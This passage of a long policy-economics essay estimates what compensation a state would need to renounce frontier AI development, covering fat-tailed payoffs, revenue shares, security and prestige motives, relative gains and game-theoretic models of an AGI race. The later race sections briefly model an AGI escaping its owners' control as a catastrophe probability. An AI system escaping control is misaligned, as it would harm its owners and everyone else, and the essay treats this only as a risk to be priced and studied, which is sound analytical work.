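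Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that Nordhaus's own climate models valued consumption with the same kind of function as the theorem, so if that function gave absurd results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's recommendations were fragile too.

Nordhaus later made his conditions more precise in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Using a Pareto distribution, he showed that the theorem needs both a fat tail and a degree of risk aversion greater than one plus the tail index. He then measured large falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and estimated an index of about 4.2 for all the falls and 2.4 for the very worst. With an index of 3, risk aversion would have to exceed 4, and Weitzman himself treats 2 as a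 plausible value. But the data cover losses in economies without AGI, so they are weak evidence about the tail of M's possible gains.

Nordhaus also points out that tail outcomes can dominate the value of a situation without affecting the decision. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, for example, the damage they might do would not help a government choose between policies. Likewise, riches that foreign AI would bring M anyway don't affect its choice. The critic must therefore show that the gap in value between owning a developer and renting AI could grow without limit, which is a much stronger claim than that AI's total value could.

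### Diminishing value and tiny chances

A state that values each extra dollar less as it gets richer can have a finite price even when its average payoff is infinite. Suppose M values consumption of c times today's level at

value = 1 − 1/c.

This corresponds to a risk aversion of 2, the figure Weitzman treats as plausible. Doubling consumption raises the value from 0 to 0.5, and limitless consumption raises it only to 1. M has about a 2% chance (0.1 × 0.2) of a successful attempt in a transformed economy. Even if success brought limitless consumption, that chance would be worth 0.02, the same as a certain rise of about 2% in consumption. If M consumes everything it produces, that rise is about $41 billion a year.

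If value rises with the logarithm of consumption, it has no upper limit but rises slowly. Multiplying consumption by a Pareto-distributed amount with an index of 1 is then worth the same as a guaranteed 2.7-fold increase, even though the average multiple is infinite. A sufficiently fat tail could still make the expected value infinite, so that no finite compensation would match it, but this cannot happen if value has an upper limit.

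A government could reject both formulas. If it cares about how many people can live good lives, and more wealth would support more people, a thousand times the wealth might be worth nearly a thousand times as much. The analyst should then check whether the government applies that view to its other decisions or only to its request for compensation.

Letting remote possibilities set the price is also open to a broader objection. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. The function he and Weitzman discuss implies that society should pay however small the chance of impact, even if the probability had a million zeros after the decimal point. Similarly, anyone who could describe a large enough AI windfall could raise M's price as far as they liked without evidence that the windfall was likely.

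This objection doesn't undermine the base price. M's 2% chance is small, but governments routinely prepare for less likely events. The objection applies instead to the far end of the Pareto distribution. With an index of 1, a payoff above a million times the minimum has a one-in-a-million chance, yet such payoffs help make the average infinite.

If M ignored every chance below one in a million, it would ignore a thousand separate dangers that each have a chance of one in two million, even though together they add up to about one in two thousand. The result would depend on how finely the analyst divided the dangers. It is safer to calculate the price with and without the least likely outcomes and report both figures. If they differ greatly, a fixed payment is probably the wrong kind of contract.

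An infinite average also creates a problem for the critic. M would still have some chance of a limitless payoff after signing, perhaps because a foreign developer shared its gains or M later left the treaty. Signing and refusing would then both have infinite averages, so comparing the averages would give M no reason to refuse.

### The chance of disaster

The critic's argument counts enormous gains but not enormous losses. Suppose that if M succeeds in the transformation case, there is a 15% chance of a disaster costing it $20,000 billion, which is ten years of its present output. An attempt is then worth

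0.2 × (0.85 × 3,000 − 0.15 × 20,000) − 50 = −140 billion dollars.

M would decline, so its option would keep only the $3 billion from the large-premium case, worth about $2.6 billion today instead of $50 billion. Smaller risks also lower M's price substantially, to about $30 billion with a 5% chance of disaster and $10 billion with a 10% chance. At about 12%, an attempt in the transformation case only breaks even.

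The losses may also come sooner than the gains. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may speed up its dangers. Large gains require AI to do nearly everything, but someone could cause great harm by misusing a system that is superhuman at one task, for example to hack the financial system.

The deduction covers only the risk that M's own attempt adds. If other developers would create 12 of the 15 percentage points anyway, M faces that danger whether or not it signs. Its attempt adds the other 3 points, so the calculation becomes 0.2 × (0.85 × 3,000 − 0.03 × 20,000) − 50, or $340 billion. The price recovers to about $32 billion.

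How much risk a follower adds depends on how it affects the leader. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models disaster as a result of developing the technology, with the risk determined only by the most advanced firm's level, so a developer that trails the leader adds no risk directly. But competition can lead firms to push the technology further than a single firm would, so M could still add to the danger by keeping the leaders racing. A government that wants a high price has a reason to call its project harmless, while a payer has a reason to exaggerate the project's risks.

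### Why a share can do what a fixed sum cannot

A fixed payment needs a figure for the average payoff, which is the number nobody can estimate. A share of the payoff doesn't. Let X be the payoff, s M's chance of winning it, C the cost of an attempt and q the share that M would receive for renouncing. For any given X,

average gain from an attempt = s × X − C,

gain from the share = q × X.

If q is at least as large as s, the share gives M at least as much on average as the attempt does, for every possible value of X. This holds however fat the tail of X is, and even if its average is infinite. The share is also certain, whereas the attempt usually fails, so any state that doesn't seek risk should find the share at least as good.

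The table compares the two for M with a fixed payment of $58 billion, which is M's base price plus three years' interest. All amounts are in billions of dollars at the time of the decision.

| Payoff if an attempt succeeds | Average gain if M is free to decline | 20% share | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4 | 58 |
| 300 | 10 | 60 | 58 |
| 3,000 | 550 | 600 | 58 |
| 300,000 | 59,950 | 60,000 | 58 |

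A fixed payment that is generous if AI disappoints would be trivial if AI far exceeded expectations. A share of the payoff would grow with it, so the payer would owe a large amount only if the payoff were large.

M might accept less than 20%, since it also avoids the cost and risk of an attempt. At a payoff of $3,000 billion, a share of about 18.3% matches the average gain from an attempt after costs. M would accept a still lower share if extra money is worth less to it the more it has. If the value M places on money follows the logarithm of its ten-year output, a one-in-five chance of $300,000 billion is worth about the same to it as a certain 5% of that sum. If M's chance in a transformed economy is 5%, as the more realistic estimate suggested, its share in that case needn't exceed 5%.

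One of the four assumptions behind the result is that M receives a share of the same payoff it gives up. Most of M's $3,000 billion would be extra output from its own firms, so a fifth of an American developer's profits could be far too little. A contract based on the payer's extra national output might come closer, but the two sides would have to agree on what the payer's national output would have been without AI.

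A share of the payoff also has value only if someone builds AGI safely. If the agreement keeps everyone from building it, M's share is worthless, and M would need a fixed payment unless it was convinced that AGI was too dangerous for anyone to build. A share suits a deal in which a few states continue development and the rest hold back.

The payer must also keep its promise, which is doubtful when the debt could exceed M's whole economy and the payer controls the most powerful AI in the world. The payer could reduce the sum at stake by combining a fixed payment for ordinary outcomes with a share of any payoff above an agreed threshold.

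Finally, money must be able to compensate for the loss. A fifth of the payoff might replace the income M could have earned, but it would not necessarily protect M from a neighbour with better weapons.

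## Security, prestige and gains relative to rivals

M's base price of $50 billion includes only what a frontier developer would add to M's economy. Governments also want advanced technology for defence, for votes and for standing abroad, and they may refuse a profitable deal that makes a neighbour stronger. None of these has a market price, so a government that wants a high payment can put almost any figure on them. An analyst can estimate their value more reliably by asking what M would have to buy to replace each one.

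### Sorting the motives

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) compares three explanations. The first is that states build the bomb for security, to deter threats they can't meet in any other way. The second is domestic politics, where scientists, officers and politicians push for the bomb because it brings them budgets or votes, whether or not the country needs it. The third is that states follow norms, or shared beliefs about how a modern state behaves, so a government may want the bomb for much the same reason that a small country wants a national airline. Sagan accepts that security explains the most cases, but he thinks the other explanations fit some important ones better.

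India is Sagan's main example of a nuclear decision driven by domestic politics. It tested a nuclear device in May 1974, ten years after China's first test. Sagan argues that if fear of China had been the reason, India would have rushed to build a weapon or worked hard to get a guarantee from a nuclear power, and it did neither. The defence minister reportedly heard of the final decision only ten days before the test, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. A recession and riots had made the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, unpopular, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that no firm evidence shows why she approved it.

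Leaders nearly always give security as their reason, so M's account of its motives is weak evidence. Whether the motive is security or domestic politics affects the price, because what a domestic group gives up is usually not a loss to the country as a whole. If a national programme would give M's AI ministry a budget of $5 billion, M's taxpayers would have to pay that $5 billion. The price shouldn't include the ministry's lost budget, although the ministry may still be able to block the deal. Sagan suggests offering weapons scientists other research, and the payer could make a similar offer to M's AI researchers for much less than $5 billion.

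One motive can also be counted under two headings. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* concludes from several case studies that security concerns shape both the domestic politics and the norms. M's voters might be proud of a national developer mainly because they think it keeps them safe. Suppose M says that the protection is worth $30 billion and the pride another $20 billion. The analyst should ask how much M would still pay for the pride if an ally already protected the country. If the answer is $5 billion, the protection and the pride are worth $35 billion together.

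### What the same protection would cost

The security M would get from a national developer is worth no more than the cost of the cheapest equally good substitute. Suppose the frontier premium is large, and M's armed forces would use a national developer to defend their networks and plan their operations. Without one, M would need to spend an extra $6 billion a year on ordinary defence to be as safe. It could instead rely on an ally's guarantee, which would cost $2 billion a year in bases and joint exercises, and spend another $1 billion a year in case the ally failed to come. The security from a national developer is then worth $3 billion a year, or $30 billion over ten years.

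The guarantee counts only if M would believe and accept it. Sagan recalls that Charles de Gaulle asked President Eisenhower in 1959 whether future American presidents would risk their own cities to keep Paris free. India refused to consider foreign bases after the Chinese test, and rejected bilateral guarantees because it wanted to stay non-aligned. For a state that would refuse a guarantee as India did, the relevant figure is $6 billion a year.

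These sums belong in the decision tree, because M would get the protection only if it made an attempt and succeeded. In the commodity case, the protection is worth nothing, since M could download a model that is nearly as good. If AI transforms the economy, matching that protection without a developer might cost an extra 3% of GDP each year, or $600 billion over ten years. Adding $30 billion to the value of success in the large-premium case and $600 billion in the transformation case raises M's price from $50 billion to $62 billion. If M asked for the full $600 billion, it would be ignoring the 98% chance that it never owns a developer in a transformed economy.

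An attempt could also make M less safe. A rival that feared M's programme might sabotage or bomb its data centres. If each attempt carried a 10% chance of attacks costing $100 billion, its average value would fall by $10 billion. That would remove all the profit from an attempt in the large-premium case, and M's price without the security benefits would fall to about $47 billion.

### What states pay for standing

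The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, drew huge crowds and inspired advertisements, according to *Strengthening Nonproliferation* (Wilson, 2013). Wilson also quotes the political scientist Michelle Murray on developing countries that keep a single squadron of four or five fighter aircraft, too few to defend them but enough for an air show. The amount a government spends on such projects beyond their practical value is a rough measure of how much it values prestige.

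The same calculation works for a space programme. Suppose M spends $2 billion a year on sending astronauts into orbit, and the resulting research and engineering are worth $1.2 billion. M is paying the remaining $0.8 billion a year for standing, or $8 billion over ten years. If a frontier developer would bring M as much standing, the chance of getting one adds only about $0.6 billion to M's price. That figure may be too high, because part of the $0.8 billion may be a subsidy to politically connected contractors.

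M might not need a frontier model to gain prestige. After signing, it could still build a smaller national model, its equivalent of the small fighter squadron, which would preserve some of the standing a frontier model would bring.

Signing might even raise M's standing. According to Sagan, French leaders in the 1950s saw the bomb as a way to restore their country's rank after the war. By the early 1990s, the most recent states to seek the bomb included North Korea, Iran and Iraq, and many Ukrainian officials argued that giving up the nuclear weapons their country had inherited from the Soviet Union would do more for its reputation than keeping them. Between the two cases, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had changed which behaviour other states admired. An AI treaty with enough respected members could do the same, and prestige would then lower M's price.

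The payer can offer standing directly, often while giving up little itself. Sagan proposes permanent seats on the UN Security Council for Japan, Germany and India, on condition that they stay within the NPT as non-nuclear states. (India has never joined the NPT, and it tested nuclear weapons two years after he wrote.) An AI treaty could similarly give M a permanent seat on the body that runs the treaty's inspections.

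### Whether the first AGI would be decisive

The cost of substitutes can't be used to value the security a state gives up if no amount of ordinary defence would be enough. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the claim that the first state to control AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. The argument is that large numbers of AGI systems could greatly speed up research and production, and that a state with a vastly better economy and technology could then build overwhelming military force. If AI also improved itself, a small lead might quickly become too large to close.

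Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that the size of the lead matters more than reaching any particular level of capability first. A state at the thirtieth level might dominate a rival at the fifteenth but not one at the twenty-ninth. They add that large leads may be hard to keep, because followers can train their models on the outputs of the leader's, and spies can steal the model itself. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only the highest level would keep out the best-resourced states. They also argue that military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, which may take a long time to manufacture even with AI.

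Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the argument from self-improvement. A state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and the faster AI improves, the more likely that nobody will control it. They don't regard any of these points as conclusive. Better AI might, for example, help developers protect their models from theft.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to domination. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would give no state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or to block every missile. He reasons that nobody could test such an attack or defence realistically, and that the rival could use decoys, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident, because AI might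 make it much easier to find submarines and warheads. Even if Fearon is right, his argument applies only to states that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them.

For M, the dispute is over how likely a hostile state is to gain a decisive advantage if AI transforms the economy. Suppose the chance is 25%, and that M would be safe if it had a developer of its own. The right to build one then lowers M's risk of losing its independence by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25, or half a percentage point. Suppose also that M recently spent $40 billion on a defence programme that it expected to lower the same risk by one percentage point. At that rate, the right is worth about $20 billion, or about $4 billion if the doubters are right and the chance is only 5%. Either figure should replace the roughly $10 billion that the transformation case added to M's price for security, because both amounts cover the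 same risk.

The calculation optimistically assumes that M would catch up before the hostile state could use its advantage. A government may also act on an exaggerated fear. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong. The analyst should therefore record M's own estimate of the danger separately from the best outside estimate, because M's own estimate may decide whether it signs.

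### Grieco's formula

So far M has considered only its own gains and losses. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that states can't afford to do this. No world government protects them, and a partner that gains more today may be a stronger enemy tomorrow. A state may therefore reject a deal that makes it richer if the deal makes its partner richer still. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, sets out Grieco's formula for what a deal is worth to a state, which in words is

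utility = own gain − k × (rival's gain − own gain).

The number k measures how much the state minds a gap between its gains and its rival's, and a loss counts as a negative gain. Suppose k is 0.5 and renouncing costs M $50 billion. If M alone renounces, it falls $50 billion behind its rival, and its position worsens by 50 + 0.5 × 50, or $75 billion. If the rival also renounces and gives up $200 billion, M ends up $150 billion ahead, and its position improves by 0.5 × 150 − 50, or $25 billion. If the rival gives up only $10 billion, M falls $40 billion behind, and its position worsens by 50 + 0.5 × 40, or $70 billion.

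The next table shows the change in M's position, in billions of dollars, for other values of k.

| k | M alone renounces | Rival also gives up 10 | Rival also gives up 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| 0.2 | −60 | −58 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −75 | −70 | +25 |
| 1 | −100 | −90 | +100 |

Grieco held that k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, is above zero even between allies, but analysts have no standard way to measure it. In an example from Lieshout, a state gains 25 from a deal and its partner gains 60. Grieco's general argument implies that the state should refuse, but with a k of 0.7 his formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state should accept. With a k of 0.8 it should refuse. Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Analysts should therefore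 measure each side's gains against what it would have if the deal failed.

### From the formula to a payment

M needs less than $75 billion to make up for the loss of 75. A dollar from a third country makes M richer and also narrows its gap with the rival, so with a k of 0.5 it is worth $1.50 to M, and $50 billion is enough. If the rival pays, each dollar also makes the rival poorer and is worth $2 to M, so M needs only $37.5 billion. That rises to $45 billion if M's promise is worth $30 billion to the rival.

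When the rival gives up $200 billion, M would sign without being paid. But if the rival is equally sensitive to gaps, its position worsens by 275, and it would want about $183 billion from a third country before it signed. That payment would turn M's improvement of 25 into a loss of about 67. An outside payer can satisfy both most cheaply by giving each exactly what it loses, $50 billion to M and $200 billion to the rival. The total of $250 billion is what the payer would owe if neither state cared how the other fared.

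Equal payments can cost more than necessary. Suppose the rival gives up only 10 and the payer offers each state $50 billion. M breaks even, but the rival comes out 40 ahead, so M's position worsens by 20. M would now need about $63 billion to sign, although its own loss hasn't changed. A payer that doesn't know how much each state loses may easily make this mistake, and each state has a reason to complain that the other got too much.

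### Why rivals' gains matter, and when they matter less

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, replied that states worry about relative gains because of the constraints they face, chiefly the threat of force, so there is no need to assume that they simply dislike seeing others gain. A neighbour's new wealth is dangerous to M if the neighbour could turn it into weapons and profit from using them. If war would be ruinous for both, M can accept the neighbour's growing wealth.

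Powell's argument implies that k differs for each rival and that an agreement can change it. If an ally's guarantee lowered M's k from 0.5 to 0.1, M's loss from renouncing alone would fall from 75 to 55. The argument also implies another kind of double counting, which occurs if M has already included the cost of extra defence against a stronger neighbour and then applies k to that neighbour's gains. The analyst should use only one of these methods for each threat.

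Some gains are relative regardless of the risk of war. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) uses a dispute between India and China to argue that dividing any good is relative, because one side's larger share leaves less for the other. Scarce AI chips are similar. If M's renunciation lets a neighbour buy the chips M would have used, M should count the neighbour's benefit only once, either as part of the gap or as a separate threat.

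The political scientist Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose M would gain 10 from a deal and its partner would gain 30. If k is 0.5 and M has no other rivals, the deal is worth nothing to M. If the partner is one of ten equally important rivals and M compares itself with their average, the partner's gain raises that average by only 3, and the deal is worth 13.5 to M.

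Having many rivals also makes one rival's sacrifice less valuable to M. If one of the ten gives up 200 when M renounces, the average falls by only 20, and M's position worsens by 65 instead of improving by 25. M then has much less reason to sign without payment. If all ten rivals continue while M renounces alone, M's position still worsens by 75, because it falls behind them all.

Snidal accepted that relative gains may still matter when a few states dominate. The United States and China dominate AI, so each has good reason to watch the other's gains closely. M may have little reason to care which of them gains more, but strong reason to watch a hostile neighbour. For M, an average that gives the neighbour most of the weight is more realistic than one that weights all ten rivals equally.

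### When a freeze preserves the leader's advantage

An agreement that freezes frontier training for everyone at once can still favour whoever is ahead. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the owners of today's best models could keep using them, while M could not train anything comparable. M could run the best open model available when the freeze began, but the gap between that model and the best closed ones would last as long as the treaty did.

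Whether a freeze hurts M in relative terms depends on how the gap would otherwise have changed. Suppose the leader's AI gives it an edge over M worth $5 billion a year, and that the edge would average $20 billion a year if development continued. With a k of 0.5, a freeze today is worth $7.5 billion a year to M in relative terms. If the freeze instead comes later, when the edge has reached $40 billion a year and M would otherwise have narrowed it to $20 billion, it costs M $10 billion a year on top of its lost output. A state that expects to fall further behind should therefore want an early freeze, while one that expects to catch up should want a late freeze or a higher price.

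The agreement could reduce the problem by letting followers build up to a ceiling that nobody may pass. This would help only if M had more access to chips, and the payer would get less restraint from M. The leader could instead share its existing models or promise to retire them.

Article VI of the NPT contains a promise of this kind, committing the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. According to Sagan, the promise is a gesture to public opinion under the security explanation, because keeping it would do little to change the threats that other states face. The norms explanation predicts that other states will become less willing to forgo nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers break the promise. M's reaction to a leader that keeps its best models would likewise depend on whether M cares more about security or fair treatment.

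### When compensation strengthens a rival

A payment that leaves M no better off can still alarm its neighbour N, which is not part of the agreement. M gives up a small chance of owning a developer years from now and receives $50 billion today, which it could spend on missiles. If N counts the cash but ignores what M gave up, it will see its own position as $25 billion worse when k is 0.5. N may then ask for a payment of its own or start to arm. If M had to spend another $1 billion a year on defence in response, it would lose a fifth of its compensation over ten years.

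Reserving the money for hospitals may not reassure N, because M could then move its existing hospital budget to the army. Paying M in chips could be worse, because the measure of national AI power that Clancy and Naugle propose includes total computing capacity. M could renounce frontier models and still become more powerful by that measure. Clancy and Naugle warn that arms races can start when governments focus on an adversary's relative AI power.

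Yearly instalments would limit how much M could spend on weapons at once. The payer could also offer remote access to its models for civilian use only, which would add little to M's military strength. But if M wanted a developer mainly for protection, civilian access would replace little of what it gave up, and M would still need a security guarantee or more money for defence.

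## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: how rivals' choices change the price

The estimate of M's price so far has mostly treated its rivals' plans as fixed. But a rival's decision whether to build frontier AI may depend partly on what others do. If M's restraint leads a rival to hold back too, M benefits from signing even before it is paid. If the rival instead takes advantage of M's restraint, M loses more than its own programme.

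Game theorists describe such situations by how each side ranks four outcomes. Most of the debate about AI is over whether those rankings match a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival holds back | Best | Second |
| Both hold back | Second | Best |
| Both race | Third | Third |
| It holds back while its rival races | Worst | Worst |

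In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each goes for the stag if he trusts the other to do the same, and otherwise settles for a rabbit. Some writers call the stag hunt a trust dilemma or a coordination game.

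In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to pay or force a state to hold back, even if the state is certain that its rival will hold back too. A state in a stag hunt will hold back without payment once it is confident enough that its rival will do the same, so a payer may get more from funding inspections than from offering compensation.

Some states may not want mutual restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop AI unsafely, but only 1 each if both play safe. Game theorists call this ranking "Deadlock". Mutual safety earns more overall only if the risk of losing everything through unsafe play can build up to more than about 13%. A government that sees little danger in AI is in a similar position, and would want compensation even for a treaty that bound everyone.

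### RAND's one-round model

The multi-round game by Abraham and colleagues builds on a simpler one, in which two equal countries choose their pace only once and one of them is certain to build AGI. The letters mean the same as before: A is the winner's payoff, B the loser's, c the cost to both if either accelerates, and x a cautious country's chance of beating an accelerating rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

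(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating, before counting the danger. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, this gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table gives a country's average payoff for two values of c.

| What the country and its rival do | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It accelerates, the rival keeps to the baseline | 66 | 56 |
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
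| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |
| It keeps to the baseline, the rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |

When c is 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating against a cautious rival, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 20, it would lose 4 by accelerating, so the game is a stag hunt.

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear c whatever the other one does, so c matters to a country's choice only if the rival holds back. Let q be the chance that it will. The smallest payment that would persuade a country to keep to the baseline is then

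payment = (0.5 − x) × (A − B) − q × c.

Abraham and colleagues don't give this formula, but it follows from their payoffs. When c is 10, the country needs a payment of 16 if it is sure its rival will accelerate and 6 if it is sure its rival won't. When c is 20, it needs 6 if q is 50% and nothing once q reaches 80%. If inspections could raise q from 50% to 80% in that case, they would save the payer 6 per country.

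The two countries could also change the game without an outside payer. Suppose they agree that the winner will give the loser an amount t. The winner keeps 100 − t and the loser ends up with 20 + t, so the gap between them shrinks by 2t. With c at 10, accelerating against a cautious rival no longer pays when

0.2 × (80 − 2t) < 10,

which means t must be more than 15. If t is 20, accelerating alone yields 58 and mutual restraint still yields 60. The agreement costs neither country anything on average if both keep to the baseline, because each is as likely to receive the transfer as to pay it.

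"Restraint" in this model means developing AGI more carefully, and a country that keeps to the baseline can still win. A country that renounces AGI gives up that chance. If one country renounced and the other continued at the baseline, the first would get 20 instead of 60, so it would need a payment of 40, even with c at 20. The model can't be used to estimate what a country would lose under a treaty that stops everyone from building AGI, because it assumes that one of the two countries always builds it.

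### The case for a stag hunt

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence also make a race extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about their own survival. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would therefore have reason to attack the leader's data centres first. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to dominate their own country.

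They conclude that the United States and China would each prefer that neither built superintelligence, and that each would build it only if it expected the other to. But they also give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. It would do better to hold back if a treaty cut the chance of China building one to below 10%.

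This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work without being perfect. The data centres for such a project would be hard to hide, and inspectors could check them without learning much about a country's other uses of AI. They doubt that any realistic commitment could change how a state ranks the outcomes when its survival is at stake. By the same reasoning, compensation would not keep a leading state in a treaty if it believed its rival was cheating.

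*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler numbers. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If someone builds it and keeps control, the winner gains as much as the loser loses. If the winner loses control, both suffer a catastrophe. Building while the rival holds back is a mistake when the chance of losing control is greater than

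value of winning / (value of winning + loss from catastrophe).

If the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, a treaty makes sense only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay responds to the claim that a treaty would make sense only if the danger were well above 50%.

One reader objected that winning could be worth as much to the people in power as catastrophe would cost them, for instance if they hoped AI would greatly extend their lives. The threshold would then go back up to 50%. Even when the chance of catastrophe is above the threshold, rivals may not hold back, because each must still trust the other to do the same. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and its chance is 12%, each side must be at least 81% sure that the other will hold back. If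 the chance is 20%, each need only be 44% sure.

Some heads of AI companies have expressed a stag hunter's preferences. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Making these statements required no sacrifice, and they don't bind governments, so they are weak evidence. Grace (2026) goes further in *AI as a Trojan horse race* and questions whether going fast is clearly in a developer's own interest.

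Whether a model of AI rivalry produces a prisoner's dilemma often depends on whether it includes the danger both states share. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, much as Grieco's formula does with gains. The measure has no term for catastrophe, so slowing down for safety can only make a state less secure, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding new weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes accumulating dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

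### Four worlds for two unequal states

Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead of the other, and each can race or pause. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing has none. They express the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win, so a harm of 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

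The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all contest in which the uncertainty about who will win is 0.1. It compares equal states with a leader and follower separated by a gap of 0.3, the larger gap in the earlier table of winning chances.

| | Either of two equal states | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival pauses, when the cost exceeds | 1.6 | Any cost | 3.9 |
| Pauses even if its rival races, when the cost exceeds | 8.9 | Any cost | 17.8 |

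Roussel and colleagues describe four possible worlds. In "Preemption", two equal states put the cost below 1.6 and both race. In "Trust", they put it between 1.6 and 8.9 and are in a stag hunt. In "Safe Harmony", they put it above 8.9 and each pauses whatever the other does. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. With a gap of 0.3 between them, this happens whenever the follower puts the cost below 3.9.

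Sharing the prize makes restraint easier in this model too. If losing safely is worth 30% as much as winning safely, the cost at which two equal states can both pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect, because a state that is less sure of winning has less reason to take risks.

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk of disaster on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more. Those surveys concern advanced AI in general, but in their model they attribute all of the risk to racing. If a slower programme also carried some risk, states would gain less by pausing.

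The leader's willingness to pause at any cost is also less encouraging than it looks, because in this model someone still builds superintelligence after both sides pause, and the leader has a 95% chance of being the one. The leader gives up little by pausing, but it would give up nearly the whole prize under a treaty that stopped everyone from building superintelligence.

### Why a larger catastrophe may not deter

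Tan comes to a bleaker conclusion by looking at the moment when AGI is ready to deploy. Let V be its value, I the cost of deploying it, and π the chance that it stays under control. If it doesn't, each country loses D. The country that deploys second gets a share S of the value. On average,

deploying first = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I,

following = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines because disaster would strike both countries, whichever of them deployed first. It therefore cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Deploying first is better whenever V exceeds

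I / ((1 − 2S) × π).

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.9 and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. A country will deploy first once V exceeds 1.1, however large D is. But deployment is profitable on average only if V exceeds 2.2 when D is 10, or 12.2 when D is 100. When V is between 1.1 and the higher threshold, a country deploys even though it expects to lose, because it would lose even more if its rival went first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible catastrophe gets larger.

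Under nuclear deterrence, a state that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to avoid a nuclear war, so more destructive weapons give it more reason to wait. In Tan's race, waiting offers no protection because the rival will deploy instead.

A greater danger can speed up the race if each country thinks it is the more careful one. If a country believes that its AGI has a 90% chance of staying under control and its rival's only 85%, then with D at 10, the country would deploy once V passed 0.56, about half the earlier threshold. For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited disaster (a "warning shot") would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

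One way to change them is to give the loser a larger share. The two countries together gain from deployment only when V exceeds

(I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π,

because each would suffer the loss D. To find the share that makes a country wait until then, set this equal to the threshold for deploying first:

I / ((1 − 2S) × π) = (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D) / π.

Cancelling π and solving for S gives

S* = (1 − π) × D / (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D).

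With I at 1, π at 0.9 and D at 10, S* is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33. With D at 100, S* is 10 / (1 + 20), or 0.48. The share gets closer to one half as the danger grows, and at one half nobody gains by being first.

In the RAND example, a transfer of 15 leaves the loser with 35 out of 120, or 29%. So in both models the winner must give up a substantial part of the prize before its rival stops racing. M's 20% share in the earlier contract was instead meant to replace what M could expect to win by itself.

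Tan's other remedy is a deposit that a country would forfeit if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D to restore the right incentive, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that much if D stands for global ruin.

### Would the rival go ahead anyway?

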